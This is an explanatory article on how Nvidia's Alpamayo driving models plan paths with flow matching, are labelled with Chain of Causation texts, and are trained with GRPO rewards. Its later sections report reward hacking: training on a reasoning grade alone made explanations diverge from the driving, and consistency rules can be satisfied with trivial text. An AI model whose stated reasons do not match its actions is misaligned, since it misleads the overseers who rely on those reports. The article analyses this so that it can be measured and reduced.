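θ′ = θ + κ *v* Δ*t* + ½ κ *a* Δ*t*²

*x*′ = *x* + ½ Δ*t* (*v* cos θ + *v*′ cos θ′)

*y*′ = *y* + ½ Δ*t* (*v* sin θ + *v*′ sin θ′)

Take a car at the origin that is heading along the *x* axis at 10 m/s, and let the model predict an acceleration of −2 m/s² and a curvature of 0.02 per metre. The new speed is 10 − 2 × 0.1 = 9.8 m/s. The new heading is 0.02 × 10 × 0.1 − ½ × 0.02 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.0198 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. The position equations use the average of the motion at the start and the end of the step:

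*x*′ = 0.05 × (10 + 9.8 × cos 0.0198) ≈ 0.990 m

*y*′ = 0.05 × (0 + 9.8 × sin 0.0198) ≈ 0.010 m

The car has moved 99 centimetres forward and one centimetre to the left. After ten steps with the same two inputs, it would have turned about ten degrees and would be travelling at 8 m/s, about 0.8 metres to the left of its original line.

To steer a car around some cones at 8.7 m/s, ten steps with a curvature of +0.0066 followed by ten with −0.0066 move it half a metre to the left and leave it pointing straight ahead again. Any sequence of these numbers gives a connected path on which the car always faces the way it is moving, whereas a list of 64 separate positions can jump sideways or zigzag.

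For training, Nvidia works backwards from recorded drives to find a sequence of accelerations and curvatures whose path stays close to the recorded one, while penalizing jitter. This step would remove most of the false braking in the two-centimetre example.

Errors in this format build up along the path. A constant curvature error of 0.001 per metre puts the car about four metres to one side by the end of a 6.4-second path at 50 km/h. The equations also don't account for tyre grip. Sideways acceleration equals *v*²κ, so a curvature of 0.05 per metre at 20 m/s would require 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. The unicycle model would still produce that path. Only training or a separate check keeps the predicted values within what a real car can do.

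### From random numbers to a path

The action expert has to produce 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures that fit the scene. It starts with 128 random numbers and adjusts them all together in a series of small steps until they describe a plausible path. This method, called flow matching, is closely related to the diffusion models that generate pictures from random noise.

In training, the software takes the real sequence of controls from a recorded drive, here called *c*, after rescaling it so that accelerations and curvatures have similar ranges. It also draws a sequence ε of random numbers from a bell curve. Then it picks a number *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

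*c*ₜ = *t* *c* + (1 − *t*) ε

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the real drive. As *t* increases, the mixture moves in a straight line from one to the other, and its rate of change is always the same:

target velocity = *c* − ε

This "velocity" is the direction in which the numbers should change, and has nothing to do with the speed of the car. The action expert receives the noisy mixture, the value of *t* and the information from the backbone, and predicts a velocity *f*. Training reduces the average squared difference between its prediction and the target:

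loss = average of ‖*f*(*c*ₜ, *t*, *o*, *r*) − (*c* − ε)‖²

As before, *o* stands for the images and recent motion, and *r* for the reasoning text. When the model drives, there is no recorded *c* to aim for. The action expert starts from fresh noise at *t* = 0 and repeatedly takes a short step in the direction it predicts:

new *c*ₜ = *c*ₜ + 0.1 × *f*(*c*ₜ, *t*, *o*, *r*)

Ten of these steps, known as Euler steps, take *t* from 0 to 1. Suppose one of the numbers starts at 0.5 and should end at −2. The velocity is −2.5, so each step changes the number by −0.25, and after ten steps it reaches −2.

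The small steps matter because there is often more than one good path. For example, human drivers might pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. If +1 stands for left and −1 for right, the best prediction of the final value from pure noise is the average, 0. A single large step would go straight to 0, and the car would drive into the obstacle.

With a perfectly trained network and ten steps, a number that starts at 0.5 first moves towards the middle and reaches about 0.35 after four steps. A mixture of 0.35 at that stage is more likely to have come from +1 than from −1, so the predicted velocity turns towards the left and the number climbs to +1 over the remaining steps. Starting from −0.5, it would end at −1 in the same way. The final path is clearly one of the two options, and the initial noise determines which.

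Each run of Alpamayo therefore depends on chance in both the choice of words and the starting noise, so the resulting paths can differ a lot. *FlashDrive* (2026), a paper on making these models faster, reports that the first Alpamayo model has an average error of 1.87 metres when it proposes one path, but 0.80 metres when it proposes six and the test counts only the one closest to the recorded human drive. A car on the road can follow only one path, and it has no such recording to show which of the six to choose.

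### How the action expert uses the backbone's memory

The action expert works directly with the backbone's key-value cache instead of receiving the reasoning as text to interpret. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), each layer of the action expert in Alpamayo 1.5 attends to its own tokens, which represent the noisy controls, and to everything the corresponding layer of the backbone has stored. This requires both networks to have the same number of attention heads (parallel attention calculations) with the same dimensions. The action expert is narrower elsewhere to save computation.

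The cache holds entries for the images, the recent motion, the prompt and the reasoning. At the construction site, a token for the car's curvature one second from now can use the entry for the word "left", the entries for the image tokens that contain the cones, or both. The backbone fills the cache once and the action expert reads it at each of the ten steps, so the large backbone doesn't have to run again. During training, Nvidia also stops the action expert's errors from changing the backbone's weights, so the smaller action expert has to learn to use the cache as the backbone produces it.

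Kim and colleagues studied which parts of the backbone matter for producing the text and which matter for producing the path. Using 100 driving clips, they ranked each attention head and internal channel by how much they estimated its removal would change the text error and the path error. The two rankings largely agreed up to layer 21 (the layers are numbered 0 to 35) and then diverged. In the late layers, the parts that mattered for the text worked mostly on text tokens, while those that mattered for the path also worked on images and recent motion.

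So the path can depend on the images directly as well as through the written reason. The study measures the importance of the model's internal parts, so it can't show how much the path would change if the written reason changed.

Kim and colleagues also found that the action expert has a lot of spare capacity. After cutting down the model's backbone, they removed 93.75% of the internal channels that the action expert uses to process each token between attention operations, and the open-loop errors hardly changed. Apparently, the cache already holds much of what the action expert needs, and a fairly small calculation can turn it into a path.

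### Trajectory tokens that only training uses

The backbone also learns to write trajectories as tokens, a form that the car never uses. For training, Nvidia divides the ranges of possible accelerations and curvatures into equal intervals and gives each interval its own special token. If the acceleration intervals were 0.1 m/s² wide, for instance, −2.03 and −1.98 m/s² might both become the token for −2.0. A trajectory has 64 steps with two numbers each, so it takes 128 tokens, which follow the reasoning in the training text.

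This lets the backbone learn about driving the way it learns language, by predicting the next token. To predict the controls after "Nudge to the left", it has to connect the words with the motion they describe, and some of what it learns ends up in the keys and values that the action expert later uses. The tokens also help with the later stage of training by trial and reward, which requires the probability of the model's own output, because the backbone already assigns a probability to each token it writes.

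The model doesn't use these tokens when it drives. The backbone would have to write them one at a time, each with a full pass through billions of parameters, whereas the action expert handles all 64 time steps at once, in ten passes through a much smaller network. Rounding to the nearest interval would also make the motion slightly uneven. The caption to the overview diagram in *Alpamayo-R1* is confusing on this point because it describes the action expert as converting the discrete tokens into a path. In the paper's detailed account, the tokens are used only in training. In the documentation of the released software, Nvidia's *Alpamayo1 Action Runner*, the action expert likewise starts from the cache once the backbone has finished writing.

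The model has therefore learned two ways of producing a path, and they can disagree. If the backbone would have generated tokens for braking, nothing in the design forces the action expert to brake as well. Any agreement has to come from training and from the images and text they share.

### What flow matching gains over writing tokens

*Alpamayo-R1* compares flow matching with an autoregressive decoder, which generates the trajectory token by token. The two models are the same size, were trained on the same data and receive route guidance. The closed-loop measure is the at-fault AlpaSim score, the average number of kilometres driven in the simulator between incidents. An incident is leaving the road or coming too close to another road user. Close encounters don't count if the other road user came up from behind. Comfort is the share of predicted trajectories whose acceleration stays within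 a comfortable range.

| Measure | Autoregressive | Flow matching |
|---|---:|---:|
| minADE6 at 6 seconds (lower is better) | 0.681 m | 0.644 m |
| At-fault AlpaSim score (higher is better) | 0.59 ± 0.17 km | 1.27 ± 0.34 km |
| Comfortable acceleration | 44% | 97% |

The open-loop error falls by only about 5%, while the distance between incidents more than doubles. One possible reason is that jerky changes of speed barely affect that error but disturb the car's motion in the simulator. The ranges for the two AlpaSim scores don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

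It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from flow matching, because the models also differed in other ways. The autoregressive model in this test generated only six tokens instead of the 128 described above, using a separate network that had learned to compress a whole trajectory into a very short code. Nvidia chose this to make the decoder fast, but six tokens may be too few to describe a smooth drive. The flow-matching model also had the advantage of predicting acceleration and curvature, which probably accounts for part of the gain in comfort. In a fairer test of flow matching alone, both decoders would predict acceleration and curvature, and the autoregressive one would generate all 128 tokens, however long that took.

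The flow-matching model took five steps of 0.2 instead of the usual ten, which the researchers report made a negligible difference to its performance. The result is still a convincing reason to use flow matching in a car, because it beat the six-token decoder, the quick alternative, on all three measures and ran slightly faster.

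## What is a Chain of Causation, and how are the examples made?

Nvidia's team designed the Chain of Causation (CoC) format to avoid three faults that it found in the driving explanations other researchers had published.

### Vague advice, sunny weather and causes from the future

*Alpamayo-R1* draws its bad examples from the public datasets DRAMA, CoVLA and Impromptu VLA. In one example, a person is pushing a trolley along the road towards the car, and the explanation ends with "Please be cautious." A driver could follow that advice by braking, moving over, or driving on with a foot near the brake. An explanation that fits all of these paths doesn't help the network choose between them, so in the notation used earlier, p(τ | *o*, *r*) is almost the same as p(τ | *o*).

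Other explanations name causes that had little to do with the driving. For example, the text for a car on a highway includes the sunny weather and the absence of a traffic light. The weather would have been the same if the driver had braked, so it doesn't explain the driver's choice. A network trained on many such texts learns to include irrelevant details like the weather in its explanations.

The researchers call the remaining fault causal confusion. It arises when the person or program writing the explanation has seen the whole video. Suppose a driver slows beside a parked van, and two seconds later a child runs out from behind it. Someone who has watched the whole video may write "Slow down because a child is running into the road", although no child was visible when the driver slowed. A network trained on that label learns to report children who do not appear in its input.

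### One decision and its causes

A CoC example consists of a driving decision, the facts that caused it (which the researchers call critical components), and text that links the two. The decision comes from a fixed list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions. An example can include at most one of each kind.

| Speed (longitudinal) | Steering (lateral) |
|---|---|
| Keep to a target speed | Stay in the lane |
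| Follow the vehicle ahead | Move over within the lane |
| Adapt to a curve, hump or other road feature | Move over across the lane line, then return |
| Adjust speed to find a gap | Change lanes |
| Speed up to overtake | Merge or split, as on a slip road |
| Yield to another road user | Turn |
| Stop for a red light, stop line or similar | Pull over |
| | Abandon a manoeuvre and return to the lane centre |

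The definitions separate manoeuvres that look alike. For example, slowing behind a car in the same stream of traffic counts as following, while slowing for a pedestrian or a car that cuts in counts as yielding. Because every text is tied to an entry on the list, software can compare it with the recorded path, which it couldn't do with a vague text such as "Please be cautious".

The list of causes is open-ended because nobody can list in advance everything that might make a driver brake. The researchers suggest seven categories: other road users and objects, traffic lights, stop and yield signs, road features, lanes, the planned route, and special conditions such as bad weather or construction. Labellers record only what directly influenced the decision, and mark whether they are unsure what another road user will do.

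They also prefer the nearest cause. If a car is third in the queue at a red light, its text should name the stopped car ahead and leave out the light. *CASCADE* (2026), a dataset built on Nvidia's public driving clips, instead records the full chain, such as when a car stops because a van ahead has stopped for a stop sign. Naming only the nearest cause is simpler, but it doesn't distinguish a van waiting at a sign from one that has broken down, which a driver may need to go round instead of waiting behind.

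### What to leave out at an all-way stop

At an all-way stop, a common junction in the United States, every approach has a stop sign and drivers normally go in the order they arrived. Suppose a black SUV is already waiting on the left when the ego vehicle arrives. The ego vehicle pauses at its line and starts to roll forward, but the SUV pulls out and the ego vehicle's driver brakes. The speed decision is to yield, and the steering decision is to stay in the lane. A suitable text would be "Yield to the black SUV from the left because it reached the all-way stop first and is entering the junction."

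| Detail | Include it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The SUV arrived first and is pulling out | Yes | The driver braked for it |
| Every approach has a stop sign | Yes | The order of arrival matters only because of the signs |
| It is sunny and the road is wide | No | Neither fact explains the braking |
| A cyclist is waiting behind the SUV | No | The driver would have braked without her |
| The SUV then stalls in the junction | No | This happens after the decision |
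| The car later drives straight on | No | This is a separate decision |

Nvidia's own texts are not always this strict. *Alpamayo-R1* presents the model's output at a similar junction as a success. A black SUV and a white pickup truck are crossing ahead of the car, and the model's text correctly gives the stop sign and the two vehicles as the reasons for stopping. But it then continues: "After stopping, ego accelerates and continues straight, maintaining lane position." This is a second decision, which the driver had not yet made. The reference text for the same scene also ends with a prediction that the car will probably proceed.

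### Half a second before the driver reacts

Each recorded clip lasts 20 seconds, and the driver may be doing nothing that needs explaining for much of that time. Nvidia therefore uses rules to find clips with a clear decision, and balances them across sixteen kinds of scenario. In eleven of these, the driver reacts to something, such as a speed bump or a vehicle cutting in. The other five involve watching or preparing, such as waiting for a gap to change lanes.

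In a reactive scenario, the label belongs to a single moment called the keyframe, usually about 0.5 seconds before the driver starts to brake, steer or accelerate. Drivers generally take longer than that to respond to what they see, so the cause should already be visible. If a driver was already slowing when a traffic light turned red, the keyframe is instead the moment the light changed, because a label about a red light would make no sense earlier. For scenarios that involve preparation, Nvidia marks a period of time and takes keyframes from it.

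Each example contains the two seconds before the keyframe and the six seconds after it. The causes must come from the first two seconds. The model has to write the reason and predict the path without seeing the other six.

However, the released version of the first model receives only 0.4 seconds of video. At the all-way stop, a labeller watching two seconds of history can see that the SUV was already waiting when the ego vehicle arrived. The last 0.4 seconds would show two vehicles near their stop lines, but not which came first. A label can therefore follow every rule and still name a cause that isn't in the video the model receives.

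### How people write the labels

Human labellers first mark the critical components in the two seconds of history. They then review the full eight seconds and discard the example if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they pick the first speed and steering decisions after the keyframe and write a text that uses only the marked components as causes, plus any route instruction or traffic rule that applies. The labelling tool separates the history from the future, plots the car's speed, acceleration, steering and turn signals, and shows the lanes and surrounding objects from above.

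A second person checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10% to 20% of them again, depending on how well each labeller has been doing. A label fails if its explanation is circular, gives the wrong cause or omits a necessary condition. If the labeller finds no cause in the history, they must record it as unobserved, so that they don't invent a reason when a driver braked for something the cameras missed.

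This work is slow. Experts needed between half an hour and two hours to annotate each 20-second clip in *CASCADE*, or roughly 1,000 to 4,100 hours for all 2,066 clips. A CoC label is much simpler, but Nvidia's paper describes a dataset of 700,000 video segments. If each took five minutes, people would need about 58,000 hours to label them all, not including any checking.

The researchers therefore want people to verify only about 10% of the labels, or around 70,000. They plan to train the model further on human-written labels once they have more of them, so the paper's results depend mainly on automatic labels.

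### How GPT-5 writes the rest

To label clips automatically, software first converts the recorded path, ten times a second, into meta-actions. The fourteen meta-actions include "gentle decelerate", "steer left" and "stop". A driving decision usually contains several. For example, a lane change to the left might consist of steering left, steering briefly right to straighten up, and going straight. The software treats each change of meta-action as a possible moment of decision and places a keyframe there.

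OpenAI's GPT-5 then receives the video along with the car's path, speed and meta-actions. It is told to look for causes in the two seconds of history, and to use the following six seconds to work out which decision the driver made. It ranks the causes by importance, keeps those that directly influenced the decision, and writes the text.

To save computation, GPT-5 gets only two images per second, so the history contains about four moments and can miss a flash of a turn signal. The safeguard against labelling later events as causes of a decision is also weaker than for human labellers, because it depends on GPT-5 following an instruction. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a later system whose labelling method was inspired by Nvidia's, stores observations from after the decision separately from the information available at the time. People also correct its automatic labels, and the corrections help improve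 the labelling model.

### GPT-5 marks its own work

Nvidia also used GPT-5 to judge the labels on a test set of 2,000 examples. The researchers gave it true-or-false questions about whether the text had the right decision, whether it contained the causes, and whether those causes explained the decision. They did not ask for an overall mark because that would have made arbitrary answers more likely. When people evaluated the same automatic labels, their judgements agreed with GPT-5's 92% of the time.

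That is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 can apply these criteria much as people do, though its strength depends on how varied the answers were. If 90% of the correct answers were "true", a judge that always answered "true" would reach 90% agreement. Average agreement can also be high even when agreement on unusual scenes is poor.

By this measure, CoC texts scored 132.8% higher for causal relationships than free-form explanations, or 2.3 times as high. If the score cannot exceed 100%, the free-form texts must have scored below 43%. Some of the gain comes from the test rewarding an explicit decision with listed causes, which only the CoC format requires. The improvement is still useful for training a driving model, because the decision and its causes connect the text to the car's path.

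The result is less convincing because the same model writes and judges the labels. If GPT-5 misses a dim brake light when writing a label, it may well miss it again when checking the label and mark a wrong explanation as correct. The human comparison offers some protection, but a stronger test would have a different model or a panel of people score both kinds of text without being told the source of each.

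### Nobody asked the driver

Even a careful human labeller sees what the driver did next and writes down a plausible reason for it, which may not be the driver's own. In the earlier construction scene, a labeller would probably give the cones as the reason for moving left. That may be the best reason, and a good one to teach, but the driver may have been following the car ahead.

Labellers mark the causes before looking at what happens next, which reduces hindsight bias but doesn't eliminate it. They can still infer that something is about to happen, because the keyframe falls half a second before a reaction. A checker can confirm that the cones were there and would justify the move, but not that the driver moved because of them.

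Training on these labels therefore leads the model to generate reasons that people find sensible for a human's driving, but those reasons are not necessarily the causes of the model's own driving.

### From 700,000 texts to 3.7 million

The private collection has grown a great deal since the paper. Nvidia's fact sheet lists about 3 million CoC texts for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, and about 3.7 million for Alpamayo 2 Super. Outside researchers have far less to work with, since the public set has 1,728 human-verified labels on 1,450 training clips and 349 on 290 validation clips.

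Nvidia's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced these labels in March. Nvidia also promised an automatic labelling program, which it has since released. The program finds the meta-actions in a recorded path, selects keyframes, and passes them to a vision-language model that writes the texts. Developers can use a commercial model or run one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on their own computers. No person takes part, so the labels depend heavily on which model the developer chooses.

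Alpamayo 2 Super can also write labels. By default it receives the recorded future path, as GPT-5 did. If there is no recording, Nvidia suggests having the model predict a path and treating that prediction as the observed future. The resulting label explains a manoeuvre the model predicted, rather than a human's decision.

In an internal test on 8,000 clips, labels from Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.652 for similarity to expert labels, compared with 0.450 for a Qwen model of about the same size. Another Nvidia model did the scoring. The same article gives the same two scores for a separate test in which the models answered questions about driving scenes, so one of the pairs may be a copying error.

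On Nvidia's public benchmark for reasoning about rare scenes, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, so a developer who wants the best labels may do better with a large general model.

Nvidia's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) lets outside teams compete on the same task. The organisers withhold the reference texts for 260 events in 199 clips, and a model called AlpaJudge scores each submitted explanation by how well it matches the reference. In October they removed 24 other events because *CASCADE* included human annotations of those events' clips. A second ranking, for automatic labelling, uses the 290 validation clips. Nvidia has published labels for those clips, so a high score is weaker evidence that a labeller will work well on new scenes.

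### WorkDrive: the format in roadworks

Other groups have already adopted Nvidia's approach to labelling. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to roadworks in *WorkDrive*, using ROADWork, a public dataset that contains driving videos and paths but no reasons for the driving decisions. They argue that vision-language models can detect cones and barriers but tend to base their explanations on more familiar things, such as traffic lights and pedestrians.

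Their remedy is to give the labelling model a list of facts before it writes anything. Separate vision programs find objects in 45 roadwork categories and 11 general ones, estimate which are closest, and track them from image to image. The labelling model, either GPT-5.2 or a Qwen model, then works in four steps:

1. It sees images from before and after the keyframe and picks the speed and steering decisions from 28 categories.
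2. It looks for causes using only the keyframe and the two images before it.
3. It combines the decision and the causes into one text, without seeing any images.
4. GPT-5.2 reviews the result against the whole clip and gives it a score out of ten. Labels below eight are thrown away.

Nvidia's human labellers mark the causes before they name the decision, but the labelling model already has the decision when it starts identifying causes. Its list of objects also contains information about the future, because it separates objects near the path the driver later took from those further away. Hiding the later images therefore only partly guards against hindsight. The driving model never receives this list, so the information can't leak directly into its test results.

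One person with experience in autonomous driving scored 100 of the labels, and GPT-5.2 agreed with that person on whether a label passed in 92% of cases. This matches the figure in Nvidia's paper, but with only 100 labels, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 96%, and the comparison depends on one person's judgement.

Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,331 keyframes from 801 clips and tested it on 2,032 keyframes from another 110 clips. The model received three images and the car's recent positions, and predicted the car's path over the next six seconds. The errors below are average distances in pixels within the camera image, and the collision rate is the share of predicted paths that hit an obstacle.

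| Version | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Path only | 12.10 | 14.66% |
| With reasoning text | 11.87 | 12.34% |
| With reasoning text and a steering meta-action | 11.01 | 11.49% |
| After further training for consistency | 10.68 | 7.03% |

The paper reports that its roadwork CoC reduced error by 9.0%, but the reasoning text alone reduced it by only 1.9%. The rest of the reduction came after the researchers added one of five steering meta-actions, such as "steer left". They did not train a version with the meta-action and no text, so the reasoning text may contribute little to the path's accuracy.

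The last version was also trained with reinforcement learning, including a reward for matching its path to its stated steering direction. Its error fell by another 3.0%, and predicted collisions dropped from about 233 to 143 of the 2,032 test examples. A pixel covers more road in the distance than close to the car, so the errors don't convert directly to metres. All of these results are also open-loop, so the predicted collisions don't translate directly into real crashes.

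Adding the list of objects reduced the error but did not always make the paths safer. Before the consistency training, labels that GPT-5.2 wrote with the list led to an average error of 11.01 pixels, compared with 11.37 without it. However, the collision rate was 11.49% with the list and 10.74% without it. After that training, the version with the list was better on both measures.

Cheaper labels also worked almost as well as expensive ones. With the list of objects, Qwen's labels initially led to an error of 11.58 pixels, about 5% more than with GPT-5.2's labels, but consistency training cut the gap to about 1%. That is encouraging for developers who run Nvidia's open labelling program with a local model, if they can afford the extra training.

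## How is it trained to reason, and to act as it says?

Alpamayo's backbone can answer questions about images before it is trained to drive. *Alpamayo-R1* describes three stages of driving training. First, the model learns from ordinary driving recordings to output trajectories. It then learns from the CoC examples to write a reason before the trajectory. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it generates its own reasons and trajectories, and software scores them.

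### What imitation teaches, and what it misses

In the trajectory stage, the backbone learns to predict the 128 tokens that describe a human's drive, and the action expert learns to recover the same drive from noise. The backbone's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, a measure called cross-entropy. A correct token adds 0.05 to the loss if the backbone gave it a probability of 95%, and 3.2 if the probability was 4%.

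The CoC stage, known as supervised fine-tuning, applies the same score to the text as well. For each of the 700,000 examples, training raises

log p(*r*, τ | *o*)

which is the log-probability of the labelled text *r* and the human's trajectory τ together, given the images and recent motion *o*. The network learns to write what the labeller wrote and then to drive as the human drove.

Nvidia's researchers see several problems with stopping there. GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and a network that imitates them copies their mistakes. It may memorise common phrases without learning when they apply. It may also name causes that are not in the scene, or plan a path that contradicts its own text.

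Cross-entropy penalizes an invented cause only slightly. Suppose the label ends with "clearance from the construction cones", but the network would have written "parked car". The text in Nvidia's timing test was 40 tokens long, making 168 tokens with the trajectory, and the wrong noun affects about two of them. If every token counts equally, that is roughly 1% of the total, although the error ruins the explanation. The network can also predict the noun fairly well by learning which obstacles the labels mention most often, with little use of the images.

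The contradictions have another source. Imitation uses teacher forcing, which means the model always predicts the trajectory tokens after the labelled text, and that text usually fits the human's path. On the road, the model predicts them after its own text, which may be wrong, and it hasn't been trained to do that. The images alone are also often enough to predict the path well, so imitation does little to make the path depend on the words.

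*Alpamayo-R1* includes examples of both faults. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's text for one construction site describes following a red car on a wet road but omits the barriers. At a stop sign, the text describes the car stopping and then accelerating, but the path stops halfway and never starts again. In a third scene, the text describes the car following the vehicle ahead in its lane, but the path drifts out of the lane.

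### Comparing answers within a group

During reinforcement learning, the model switches to training on its own outputs. For each scene, it generates several rollouts, each made up of a text and a path. Software gives each rollout a score called the reward, and training makes the rollouts with higher rewards more probable.

Nvidia's method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for training language models in mathematics. It compares the rollouts for one scene with each other. A rollout's advantage *A* is its reward *r* minus the group's average reward:

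*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (average *r* of the group)

In this invented example, the model produces a group of four rollouts for the cones in the earlier construction scene, where the human driver moved left. Each rollout gets three scores, which are simply added here for illustration. The grade rates the text, scaled here from 0 to 1. The match is 1 if the path follows the text. The path penalty grows with distance from the human's path.

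| | Text | Path | Grade | Match | Path penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Nudge left to clear the cones | Moves left | 1.0 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | +0.8 |
| B | Nudge left to clear the cones | Straight on | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| C | Keep the lane because the road is clear | Straight on | 0.2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| D | Slow down for the cones | Slows down | 0.6 | 1 | −0.3 | 1.3 | +0.2 |

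Nvidia's version of GRPO turns the advantages into weights that add up to one:

weight of rollout *i* = exp(β *A*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(β *A*ⱼ) over the group)

The number β controls how strongly the weights favor the best rollouts. With β = 1, the weights are 48% for A, 12% for B, 14% for C and 26% for D. Training raises the log-probability of each rollout in proportion to its weight. If all four weights were 25%, the effects would cancel out on average. Training therefore makes A more probable and B and C less probable, and hardly changes D.

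The usual version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, as *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) does to train a model to interpret tumour images. With that division, four rollouts with nearly equal rewards can change the network as much as four with very different rewards. Nvidia's formula omits the division, so a group with nearly equal rewards has little effect. In both versions, a reward matters only when it varies within the group. If none of the four paths hits anything, the collision penalty has no effect for that scene.

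Another term in the formula penalises the network for moving away from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. This limits how far training can exploit flaws in the rewards and helps preserve the language and driving skills the network has already learned.

This sampling and scoring takes a lot of computation, so Nvidia picks scenes where the network's probabilities differ most from those the rewards justify. If the network gave B a probability of 60% in the example, the scene would be a good candidate, because B's reward justifies only about 12%. Nvidia mixes these scenes with a similar number of random ones, so that training isn't limited to the network's worst errors.

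GRPO optimizes the trajectory tokens that the backbone generates, but the car follows the path generated by the action expert. If training makes those tokens more consistent with the backbone's text, the car's driving benefits only to the extent that the action expert's path reflects the improvement through the key-value cache.

### The three rewards

A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason, grades the driving model's reasoning text from 0 to 5. It receives that text, the labelled CoC text, and the camera images from the last moment before the decision. The text gets 5 if its behaviour and causes fully agree with the label, and 3 if the behaviour is roughly right but the reasons are incomplete or slightly wrong. It gets 1 if the behaviour is wrong, and 0 if the text is unrelated to the label or says the opposite.

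The researchers argue that such models can check a driving explanation reliably even when they are poor at writing one. That is plausible, especially when they have the labelled answer to compare it with, but the comparison also carries the label's errors into the reward. If GPT-5 overlooked a road worker and wrote only about the cones, an explanation that correctly named the worker could receive a lower score. Noisy labels were one reason for adding reinforcement learning, but this reward can do little to correct them.

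The grader does not receive the predicted path, so Nvidia adds a separate reward for consistency. Software converts the path into meta-actions such as "steer left", extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text, and compares the two using fixed rules. The reward is 1 if they agree in both speed and steering. It is 0 if they don't, or if the software can't find a recognised driving decision in the text.

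This check tests only the manoeuvre, not the cause given for it. If the path moves left, "Nudge left because of the lorry" and "Nudge left because of the cones" both earn a reward of 1, so the reward does little to ensure that the stated reason is the real one.

Rules like these can also encourage a network to write text just to satisfy them. *CLARity* (2025) uses consistency rewards to train language models that answer questions. When it tested a reward based on matching fixed patterns in the text, answer accuracy fell by 11.4%, and the responses became shorter and concentrated on fitting the patterns. Alpamayo is less exposed to this, because CoC texts are short by design and the path has to match as well. But as Rollout C in the example shows, it can still earn the reward easily by stating that the car will keep its lane and then keeping it.

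The remaining reward concerns the trajectory itself. With its penalties written as minus signs, it is:

trajectory reward = −*a* × (distance from the human's path)² − *b* × collision − *c* × jerk

Collision is 1 if the path hits something and 0 if it doesn't. Jerk is how fast the acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term counts. A path that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres gets the same collision penalty as one that misses by two metres, although the distance term may penalise the closer path if the human driver left more room.

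### Better explanations, worse agreement

Nvidia tested the rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a twentieth the size of Alpamayo 1. For each scene, the researchers evaluated the most probable of six rollouts, so the path errors are not comparable with minADE6 scores.

| Training | Path error | Grade for the text | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
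| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the grade rose by 45%, but consistency fell from 0.62 to 0.53 and the path error grew by seven centimetres. If the consistency score is the average of the 0-or-1 reward, the text and the path failed to match in 47% of cases, up from 38%.

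The researchers conclude that rewarding only the reasoning can produce fluent explanations that are disconnected from the model's actions. After this training, the explanations scored higher for agreement with the labels, which describe what the human driver did, but they described what the model was about to do less accurately. Someone reading only the explanations would have thought the model had improved a great deal.

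In the invented group, rollouts A and B contain the same sentence, so they get the same grade. If the grade is the only reward, both have an advantage of +0.3, and training encourages the model to write "Nudge left" and drive straight on as much as to write it and move left. A judge's approval of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the car will act on it, and training for that approval can make the evidence weaker.

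Nvidia gives no error ranges for these figures, so a fall of 0.09 in one experiment would be weak evidence by itself, but similar results elsewhere make it more believable. *PuzzleCraft* (2025), a paper on training vision-language models on puzzles with reinforcement learning, also reports that the reward can improve while the reasoning becomes less consistent with the answer. In its experiments, this consistency tended to rise early in training and could fall later.

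Adding the consistency reward solved much of the problem. The consistency score rose to 0.85, 37% higher than before reinforcement learning, and the path error fell 9.4% to 1.92 metres. Neither of the rewards in use measured the distance from the human's path. The error probably fell because the grade pulled the text towards the human's decision, while the consistency reward pulled the path towards the text.

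Adding the safety reward then cut the rate of close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%, compared with 6.9% before reinforcement learning. The other measures barely changed, which suggests that the reward made paths safer without making the model less accurate or consistent. However, Nvidia did not test the safety reward by itself, so the same reduction might have been possible without any reward for the text.

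Even with all the rewards, the consistency score was 0.83, so about one rollout in six failed the check. Some of these will be texts that the software could not interpret, and in the rest the model wrote one thing and planned another. The rules check only the manoeuvre, so the score does not measure how often the model gives the wrong cause for it.

### The grader measures its own success

The same kind of judge, using the same rubric, supplied both the reward and the grade that rose from 3.1 to 4.5. Reinforcement learning pushes a network towards whatever the judge scores highly, which includes better reasoning but can also include phrasing that happens to score well. The 45% gain therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement is in the reasoning.

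An AI judge can also be inconsistent. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) trained image models that show how clothes would look on a person, and one version was rewarded by an AI judge with a list of criteria. The judge marked 11% of the criteria as failed at the start of training, 3% when the reward peaked, and 19% by the end. According to the paper, the judge was giving different verdicts on images of similar quality. The researchers also had a judge from another family of models score the results, and their ranking of the training methods held up. Nvidia could run the same check on Alpamayo's texts. *PuzzleCraft* avoids the problem by using its consistency judge only to monitor training, never as a reward.

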